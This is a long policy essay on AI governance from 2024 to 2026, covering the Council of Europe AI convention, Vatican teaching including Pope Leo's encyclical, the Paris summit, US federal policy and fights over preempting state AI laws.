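The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the United States signed the same day. A government that ratifies it must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs software for a welfare office. Its main duties are to:

- document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give the people affected enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain;
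- assess and reduce the risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate";
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban;
- maintain an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years.

For all other private companies, each government must "address risks and impacts", but it chooses how. It can apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) allows voluntary measures for this purpose and does not require new legislation. An American administration could therefore argue that promises from AI companies, like those the White House collected in 2023, were enough. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly disliked this flexibility and, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, called on member states to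 apply the convention fully to private companies when they ratify it.

The convention does not cover national defence. A government also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though other international law, including human rights law, still governs them. Under the explanatory report, ordinary police work is covered as long as national security is not at stake. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A company training a frontier model would therefore have few duties under the convention before release, even in a country that had chosen to apply the full rules to its companies.

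Parties to the convention review each other's reports and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no court to hear complaints and no inspection body.

The convention comes closest to the treaty Francis had asked for, but it falls well short. It is binding, and it deals directly with the biased or unexplained official decisions that worried him. But he wanted a treaty on the development of AI as well as its use, and he had warned against relying on developers' good intentions, which the convention allows governments to do. The disagreement over whether to bind companies therefore predates Trump's return to office, although Biden and Francis never quarrelled about it in public.

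The Holy See took part in the negotiations and was entitled to sign, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* did not list it among the 20 states and the EU that had signed by October 2026. Its reasons are unclear. It may have found the text too weak or had little need for it.

European negotiators had accepted a weaker text largely to bring in the United States, which so far has signed the convention but not ratified it. Biden left office four months after the signing in Vilnius, and the database recorded no American declaration on how the country would deal with private companies. Norway had declared that it would apply the convention's full rules to them, while Ukraine had chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), the same day Pope Leo signed his encyclical,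 and promised to apply the rules to companies through its AI Act. In October the EU was still the only party to have ratified, and the convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe.

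## The United States turns against international AI oversight, 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, ending the reporting rule for the largest models. Three days later he signed a replacement that set the goal of enhancing America's "global AI dominance", called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new order dealt mainly with domestic policy, and the administration first showed its approach to international AI agreements at a summit in Paris in February.

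### *Antiqua et Nova*

On 28 January the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published a long note on AI. Francis had approved it on 14 January, before Trump took office, so it was not a reply to the new president. America Magazine, however, reported it in the context of American and Chinese competition over AI.

Much of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is philosophy. The two departments argue that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, emotions and a conscience, while AI only performs tasks. They draw a legal conclusion from this. Since a machine cannot be morally responsible, some person or organisation must always answer for what it does. Their requests to public authorities are scattered through the text:

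- regulation should keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI, with safeguards for privacy and transparency;
- regulators should watch for excessive surveillance, which can also be turned against religious believers;
- AI-generated misinformation needs "careful regulation";
- the international community should give high priority to job security and fair wages as AI spreads through workplaces;
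- governments should reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and prohibit their use, as Francis had already asked, and put other military AI under the strictest ethical scrutiny.

The departments did not repeat Francis's December 2023 call for a general AI treaty, perhaps because they were writing mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They also relied on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level able to make them well, with support from higher levels. They wrote that families, companies, governments and international organisations should each act "at their proper levels", but did not specify which decisions belong to which.

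The note was closer to the new administration on two points than its requests for regulation suggest. The departments worried about the power of a few large companies, and Vice-President JD Vance would soon make a similar complaint. The departments also took seriously the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but considered the misuse of AI by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, worried mainly about losing control of the technology.

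### The Paris summit

The United States was not alone in losing interest in AI safety. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, the third in a series. For the first, at Bletchley Park, Britain had invited about 100 people to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. France invited more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and emphasised investment and wider access to AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI at the summit.

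Vance spoke on the second day. In his *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard"; excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would pursue growth that helped workers, whom AI would never replace. He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also compared AI's importance to that of the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

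Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it, and he invited other countries to copy the American approach if it suited them. He aimed his criticism at the EU. He said that its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke next, and CSIS noted that Vance did not stay to listen.

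In his *Message of the Holy Father Francis to the President of the French Republic* (2025), published the same day, Pope Francis repeated his warning that AI without proper human control could threaten human dignity. He asked for a public-interest platform that would help every country use AI for development and protect its own culture and language, and he asked again for the poor to have a say in regulation. He praised the summit as an example of "healthy politics" but, as in his G7 speech, did not ask for a treaty.

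The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gave him his platform, at least on paper. It announced a public-interest AI initiative, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory of its energy use. The copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and "Vatican", along with the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories in all, perhaps because the French had left the text open for late additions, as Deccan Herald reported.

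The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, which called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). This was hardly more demanding than the UN resolution the United States had drafted a year earlier. The statement created no legal duties and did not regulate companies.

### Why Washington refused to sign

The American government gave no official explanation at the time. CSIS wrote that the government had reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported wide speculation about the diversity wording.

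The text makes these accounts plausible. Its signatories supported gender equality, linguistic diversity and "sustainable" AI, and hoped to speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Three weeks later an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected those goals. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to starting a UN dialogue on governing AI, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a phrase Vance could reasonably have read as an invitation to censorship.

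Britain made almost the opposite complaint. Its spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States.

Some of the strongest critics of the American position also disliked the statement. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign it because it was vague and unambitious, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The refusal therefore prevented little actual regulation and mattered more as a precedent. At Bletchley Park the American government had joined China in signing a warning about catastrophic harm, and now it would not endorse a milder text that China had signed.

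### A new pope and Vance's interview

Pope Francis died on 21 April. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Two days later he told them he had chosen the name because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed the condition of workers in the industrial revolution. He said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that posed challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

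Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also defended workers' associations and a living wage. He argued that the state should protect people who could not protect themselves. A pope who applies this teaching to AI is likely to see some regulation as a duty of government.

Vance, who became a Catholic in 2019, led the American delegation to Leo's inaugural Mass on 18 May and met him the next day. While in Rome he gave an interview to Ross Douthat, a Catholic columnist at the New York Times. According to Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025), he said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership, at least full-scale moral leadership", on the changes AI would bring. He thought the Church was equipped to provide it and was very good at this sort of thing.

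Supporters of the pope's position have often repeated the remark since, not always with its qualifier. In the Washington Examiner article *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), the consultant Devan Patel left out "at least full-scale" and used the quotation as evidence that the Vatican and the American populist right share a framework. But Vance also said in the interview that taking direct orders from the Vatican on policy would violate the US Constitution, and that a Catholic official should make a "prudential judgment" informed by the Church's teaching. He was offering the pope a role in forming consciences while leaving decisions about law to elected officials.

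The American bishops had made a similar distinction in 1983, when they separated moral principles from their own judgement about a nuclear freeze. The distinction is harder to maintain for AI than Vance implied, because a pope's teaching that companies must answer for the harm their systems cause has little practical effect until a government enforces it.

Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while the United States stopped, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He evidently saw the danger but doubted whether one country could act on it alone. Countries usually address that problem through an international agreement.

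Relations between the Vatican and the administration were already strained, mainly over immigration. Leo had criticised the administration's policies before his election, and Vance told Douthat that several cardinals in Rome had disagreed with him strongly but respectfully. At that point, the two sides could still discuss AI politely.

### The AI Action Plan

In July the UN's telecommunications agency held its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Cardinal Parolin sent a message on behalf of Leo, who had been pope for two months. In it, the pope held developers and users jointly responsible for the ethical use of AI, as Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reported. He also encouraged participants to establish "coordinated local and global governance of AI", a phrase that American officials would soon reject.

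The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In it, the administration declared AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy". It also proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, after Congress had declined to block such rules outright.

In a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration listed organizations including the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union. It wrote that it supported like-minded countries working together on AI, but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to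 shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence.

At this stage, the policy was to stay in international organisations and change their direction. As an alternative to a treaty, the plan included exporting complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to allied countries. If most of the world ran on American AI, American rules and habits would spread with it, without negotiation at the UN.

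The administration still acknowledged some risks. It wanted a Commerce Department centre to test frontier models for dangers to national security, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The centre had been Biden's AI Safety Institute until June, when the department renamed it and dropped the word "safety". The administration also wanted more research into how models work and how to control them, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could be used to make a pathogen. Biden's officials had worried about the same risks.

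China answered within days. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that the world needed a framework for governing AI and proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI.

### September at the United Nations

In August the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. On 22 September the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the Assembly. Three research and advocacy organisations had drafted it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel prize winners and some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

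The signatories urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. These would be uses or behaviours prohibited everywhere. The organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting systems copy themselves without human permission, but left the choice to governments. This made the call easier to sign than a draft treaty but less useful to a negotiator. Campaigners in 1997 had asked governments to ban landmines, which soldiers could count and destroy, but a ban on self-copying software would need an agreed definition and test before anyone could check compliance.

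Trump addressed the Assembly the next day. He attacked the UN at length, but he also promised an international effort to enforce the existing treaty banning biological weapons with an AI verification system. He hoped the UN could play "a constructive role".

On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States would accept no attempt by international organisations to impose "centralized control" on AI or to govern it globally. He argued that a good future with AI depended on national independence and sovereignty, not bureaucratic management.

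In Paris, Vance had objected to bad international rules and asked for better ones, but Kratsios objected to global governance itself. He still left room for countries to cooperate by choice, so his speech did not strictly rule out a treaty among willing governments without a UN body to run it, though no American official proposed one.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a shorter and more radical demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support.

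More than 800 people had signed it when it launched. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, so the administration could not treat the demand as purely a left-wing cause.

The best-known Catholic signatory was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Francis on AI. American evangelical leaders also signed. These signatures show that religious concern had moved beyond biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, the main subjects of Francis's G7 speech. Benanti's signature did not commit the Holy See, however, and in January Vatican departments had still treated AI of this kind as hypothetical.

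The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which about 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for such limits, and people who agree with a general statement in a survey may not accept what it would require. Even so, the poll suggests that support for limits extended beyond foreign governments and activists.

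Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan before leaving the White House in August, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He had a point about enforcement, since the signatories did not specify who would impose the prohibition, how inspectors would recognise forbidden research, or how scientists could establish that superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build it. A purely American ban would have left Chinese laboratories free to continue, so an effective ban would have needed the kind of international authority that Kratsios had rejected a month earlier.

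### The case for refusing, and the replies

American officials spread their case against international oversight across the speeches and the plan. Taken as a whole, it is stronger than the phrase about hand-wringing suggests.

The case against international AI rules begins with the fact that nobody knew in 2025 which uses of AI would prove dangerous. Rules written then would probably prohibit some useful things and miss some harmful ones. Legislators can amend a statute when they learn more, but amending a treaty takes the agreement of many governments. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* (2025) welcomed Vance's Paris speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new things without prior official approval. Vance told technology investors in March that there were risks, but that Americans should approach AI "with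 optimism and hope".

Vance also suspected the motives of companies that asked for regulation. He argued in Paris, in a passage quoted by the newsletter From the New World, that when a dominant firm requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules will benefit the public or the firm. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments whose cost would ruin a start-up. This is a serious objection to some proposals, especially requiring companies to obtain a licence before training a model. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the biggest developers, as Biden's reporting requirement did. The Vatican's departments shared Vance's distrust of concentrated power but drew the opposite conclusion, that regulators should hold the companies to account.

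Tasioulas replied that Vance's ethical commitments arguably supported some regulation. A government that wants AI to help workers and stay free of ideological bias will sometimes have to require it to do so. The administration accepted this in particular cases. In May Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and in July he ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Civil-liberties groups objected that the July order was itself government pressure on speech.

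The administration's argument about censorship was partly about Europe and partly about China. Vance warned that authoritarian governments had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Global rules need the consent of such governments, and a duty to fight misinformation means something different in a country where officials decide what is true. European officials answered that the Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. This was a fair defence of the act, but it did not address the worry about a global agreement, under which each government would apply its own laws. The Vatican wanted careful regulation of AI-generated falsehoods, an approach Vance distrusted, but it feared the surveillance of believers as much as he did.

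The administration's strongest argument was that if the United States limited its companies under a treaty and China cheated, the result could be worse than having no treaty. China's signature in Paris proved little, since the statement required nothing of it. Supporters of red lines pointed to agreements between rivals, such as the bans on biological weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the ban, which had no inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked better because each side could watch the other destroy its missiles. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but in 2025 no government had a tested way to check from outside what a data centre's computers were doing. An agreement would need such a method first, and governments could have started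 work on one without committing to any limits.

The charge that China had captured international bodies had some basis. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, whose standards many poorer countries adopt as policy. But the Action Plan's remedy was to take part and argue back, which is hard to reconcile with rejecting global governance entirely. Li's proposal in July suggested that China would readily organise the talks if the Americans stayed away. The two UN bodies created in August also had nothing close to centralised control, since the scientific panel could summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and the dialogue was only a meeting.

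Kratsios's appeal to sovereignty was the argument Catholic teaching could best answer because, like the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, it favours decisions taken close to the people they affect. But subsidiarity also gives larger institutions a duty to help when smaller ones cannot cope, and Francis had argued in 2023 that AI crosses borders in ways national laws cannot manage alone. Whether he was right depends on the harm. An American state can stop a landlord from using a biased algorithm, but no country can prevent a dangerous model trained elsewhere from spreading across the internet.

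## American religious groups and the fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

While American diplomats were resisting international AI rules, Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop the states from making their own. Congress had passed no general AI law, so state legislatures had written many of the rules that American companies faced. Colorado had a comprehensive AI act, and California and Utah also had AI laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The religious groups that took a public position on federal preemption mostly sided with the states, and some of their leaders were Trump's allies.

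### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. Civil-rights and consumer groups called its scope "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The moratorium was part of Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed eight days later. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Republican senators therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

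On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition had been less solid than that margin suggests. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had accepted a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws, but she then decided the exemption was too weak and withdrew her support. After that, even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it.

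Eight days before the vote, the Logos & Sofia coalition of faith leaders (2025) had asked congressional leaders to drop the clause. The signatories included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Abdullah Antepli, an imam at Duke University; and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. Their letter may have added to Republican doubts, but it is unlikely to have decided the vote. Republican governors and state attorneys general, who stood to lose powers of their own, were also pressing the Senate.

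### Five grounds for concern

The coalition based its argument mainly on self-government. Its members wrote that "those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs", and they called the condition on broadband money "coercion". This is close to the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, although the signatories appealed to the American founders rather than Catholic teaching. They supported "a strong federal framework", provided it did not replace state laws. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* also gave both the federal and state governments an important role.

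The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) opposed preemption most clearly on the subject of children. Six of its committee chairmen wrote to Congress in June 2025, while the moratorium was before the Senate. The USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* lists the letter's subjects as including family life, work, health care, education, politics, war and the environment, but does not mention state preemption. In March 2026 the bishops criticised a House bill on online safety that would have overridden state laws. Of all areas, USCCB (2026) wrote, protecting children was "the last where the federal government should seek to limit states' authority". That objection covers only one kind of law, so a bishop could hold it and still support a single national rule for the companies that train frontier models.

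The faith coalition wanted to protect employees from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making", such as by software that ranks or fires them without explanation. The Catholic bishops worried more about AI replacing workers, and Archbishop Borys Gudziak made this the theme of their 2025 Labor Day statement.

All these groups also appealed to human dignity, as did the Southern Baptist Convention. Its public policy arm, ERLC (2024), had urged members of Congress to make AI policy that affirms the "God-given dignity and worth of human beings". That request was for legislation in general and came before the moratorium existed. These groups agree most readily on dignity, but dignity can justify a federal law as well as a state one, so it gives little guidance on which government should act.

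Only some religious leaders raised the danger of losing control of AI. Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and about ten other evangelicals wrote to Trump in May 2025. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that they welcomed AI that could cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also warned about automating human labour. According to 860 AM The Answer's *Evangelical Leaders Call on Trump to Lead with Godly Wisdom*, they asked for an advisory council or an existing agency to consider what AI "SHOULD do" as well as what it could do. Fox News reported that the signatories called Trump the "AI President" and believed "Divine Providence" had put him in office to guide the world on AI.

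No major American religious body appears to have campaigned for preemption. Moore and Rodriguez were closest to the White House in outlook, but in requesting a council, they did not endorse overriding the states.

### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 24 November the Word & Wisdom coalition (2025), apparently the earlier coalition with its name translated into English, sent Congress much the same letter. The letter now had 43 signatories (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*). They included more than a dozen rabbis and Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal organisation.

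Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. A draft executive order on the same subject had leaked on 20 November, and Trump signed the final version on 11 December. In it, he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- the attorney general was to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and consider withholding some broadband money and other grants from those states;
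- the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law, but he told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. The moratorium had failed in the Senate over child protection, the issue on which religious opponents were most united.

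Trump's order did little to deter the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI six months later. Colorado, however, weakened its AI act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the act since before Trump's order.

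### The case for one national standard

According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the administration argued that fifty sets of rules would raise compliance costs and slow the innovation that America needs to lead the world in AI. This worry is reasonable because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. A start-up may stay out of some states. The gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, also cross state lines, and federal agencies hold classified information about them that state officials lack. The faith leaders' argument that states are closer to the community has less force here, since a state legislature has no special knowledge of how a company should test a frontier model.

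In 2025, however, nobody had written the national standard. The moratorium would have suspended state laws for ten years without requiring Congress to replace them, and the order promised only a "minimally burdensome" framework. The argument for preemption became stronger in 2026, when members of both parties began to combine it with federal duties. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred state laws aimed at model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group found the draft too weak on the dangers of advanced AI.

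Senate negotiators went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. People concerned mainly with catastrophic risk might well accept that trade, but it is less attractive to those who want states to protect children or employees in their own way.

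### The bishops' lobbying and its results

The US Catholic bishops were lobbying for online safety laws before Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. In July 2025 they endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (USCCB 2025), a Senate bill by Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, including harm from recommendation algorithms and chatbots. The bishops could later cite the encyclical in support, since Leo calls in it for firmer regulation of AI.

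On 2 June the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States sent congressional leaders a guide to the policy implications of Pope Leo's encyclical. Its author, Father Chris Kellerman, told America Magazine that he sensed "real hunger" among lawmakers for moral guidance. Kellerman also pointed out that the pope does not address the American debate over preemption. Leo recommends particular protections, such as age limits on platforms, but Catholics can disagree about whether the states or Congress should enact them.

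Church lobbyists gave encouraging accounts of the encyclical's reception. Anthony Granado, who lobbies for the bishops, said "a lot of people are listening" in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. Jason Adkins of the Minnesota Catholic Conference said that legislative staff in his state had asked for a study group on the encyclical. That request showed interest at the state level, but the article quoted no member of Congress or congressional aide. Granado also saw a possible change of attitude in Trump's June order, which asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain models. However, the order dealt mainly with national security, and Trump had other reasons to sign it.

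The House vote on the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act is a better test, because the bishops had specifically asked Congress to respect stronger state laws and impose a duty of care. In late June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, rewrote the bill to let states pass stricter laws but left out the duty of care. Before the vote, the bishops' conference (USCCB) sent Catholics an urgent appeal, *Protect Our Children, Urge House to Include KOSA’s “Duty of Care” Standard*. On 29 June the House passed the bill without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117.

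The bishops therefore got one of their two requests, though it is doubtful that they caused this. Parents' groups had been campaigning on the subject for years. In his floor speech, quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and acknowledged parents who wanted Congress to do more. The Senate bill had 76 co-sponsors but had been stalled since 2025.

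On 16 September, the US bishops' administrative committee met representatives of technology companies and created a task force on AI under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. More than a dozen bishops then went to the Capitol to ask for AI safeguards and the Kids Online Safety Act. *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that lawmakers were about to leave until after the November elections, and that some Republicans agreed with Trump that companies should regulate themselves.

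In November Cantú told the other bishops that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". The bishops also agreed not to invest in companies whose AI technologies fail to protect human dignity, according to *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (Stanley, 2026). Other Catholic institutions use the same investment guidelines, so this decision may affect companies sooner than the lobbying.

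### Preemption at the end of 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). In July, the FTC had proposed declaring laws like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do so.

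The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone state protections for minors, laws of general application, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Most of the state powers that the religious coalitions wanted to preserve would probably survive it. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further, with a federal minimum that state laws could exceed. That version's prospects improved because Democrats were due to take control of the House in January, but it would do little for companies that want a single set of rules.

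### Divisions within Trump's coalition

American conservatives did not all share the administration's view of AI policy, though foreign governments and the Vatican could easily assume they did. Staver, Moore and Rodriguez all belong to the religious right that supports Trump. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The prevailing view in the White House was still that America would win the AI race with light regulation and fewer state laws.

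Among these critics, Bannon's group wanted more federal power over AI companies, while the faith coalitions were defending the states against the federal government. Neither of the coalitions' letters to Congress mentions an international agreement, and people who object to federal officials overriding their state's laws may not welcome a treaty that could do the same. Advocates of an AI treaty would have to persuade these groups that it would set minimum standards and leave states free to go further.

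## What Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026 asks of governments

Pope Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and published it on 25 May. It has more than 42,000 words in five chapters, and much of it is about subjects other than AI, including the history of Catholic social teaching, schools, unemployment, slavery and war. A Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter that it was no more an AI encyclical than *Laudato Si'* had been a climate one, although AI was "in a way" its central case study. Most of Leo's argument for regulating AI is in paragraphs 95 to 110, and his argument for international rules is near the end.

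In paragraph 5, Leo writes that governments need "adequate regulatory tools" to uphold justice and curb technological power, but that "the issue is not limited to regulation". States largely guided innovation in the past, but the main developers are now private, often transnational companies with more resources than many governments. Some governments may therefore be too weak to control the companies Leo asks them to regulate.

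### From private power to public law

In paragraph 95, Leo discusses private control of data and computing power, the two things a company needs most to train a large AI model. A government with little of either depends on the companies even to find out what their systems can do.

As Leo points out in paragraph 98, AI companies do not fully understand how their own models behave. Programmers build a structure and train it on data rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, and the model "grows" on that structure in ways they cannot entirely predict or explain. An inspector therefore cannot learn how a model will behave by reading its code, as an engineer might check a bridge from its drawings. Someone has to test the model and keep testing it once people are using it.

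Limited understanding also makes it easier to avoid blame. A hospital can say that it trusted the supplier, and the supplier can say that nobody could have foreseen the error. In paragraph 105, Leo calls for accountability at every stage. Two Vatican departments had already argued in January 2025 that a person or organisation must always answer for what a machine does. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts most research and development until a system is available for use, so a government that took paragraph 105 literally would have to go further than the convention.

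Leo makes his most direct request to governments in paragraph 106. He writes, "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract," and asks for strong laws, independent oversight, users who understand the technology, and politicians who accept their responsibility for it. The Rome Call of 2020 relied on companies to keep their own promises, and Leo evidently considers that insufficient. But he does not say who should provide the oversight. A state regulator, a court or an accredited private auditor could each be independent of the company, and the choice would greatly affect how much power the government gained.

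### Did Leo ask for AI to slow down?

Some early reports made the encyclical sound like a demand to slow or even halt AI. In the Associated Press article *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) wrote that Leo had appealed several times to developers and political leaders "to just slow down and reflect on what they are doing". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) went further, summarizing the encyclical as saying that society must develop strong laws and oversight before AI "is allowed to advance further".

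In paragraph 106, Leo defends caution and, at times, slower adoption of AI, and he denies that asking for this means opposing progress. "At times" means that whether to slow down depends on the case. "Adoption" means putting AI to use, for instance when a welfare office installs software to assess claims. A government can slow that through its purchasing rules, or by requiring tests first, without interfering with the training of new models.

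The Inquirer's wording would make regulation a condition of any further progress. That would go even further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which covered only one kind of AI. Leo sets no such condition in paragraph 106, and paragraph 107 is mainly about who chooses an AI system's values. The Associated Press version is fairer to his tone, since he does want people to stop and think, but it could mislead a reader looking for a policy.

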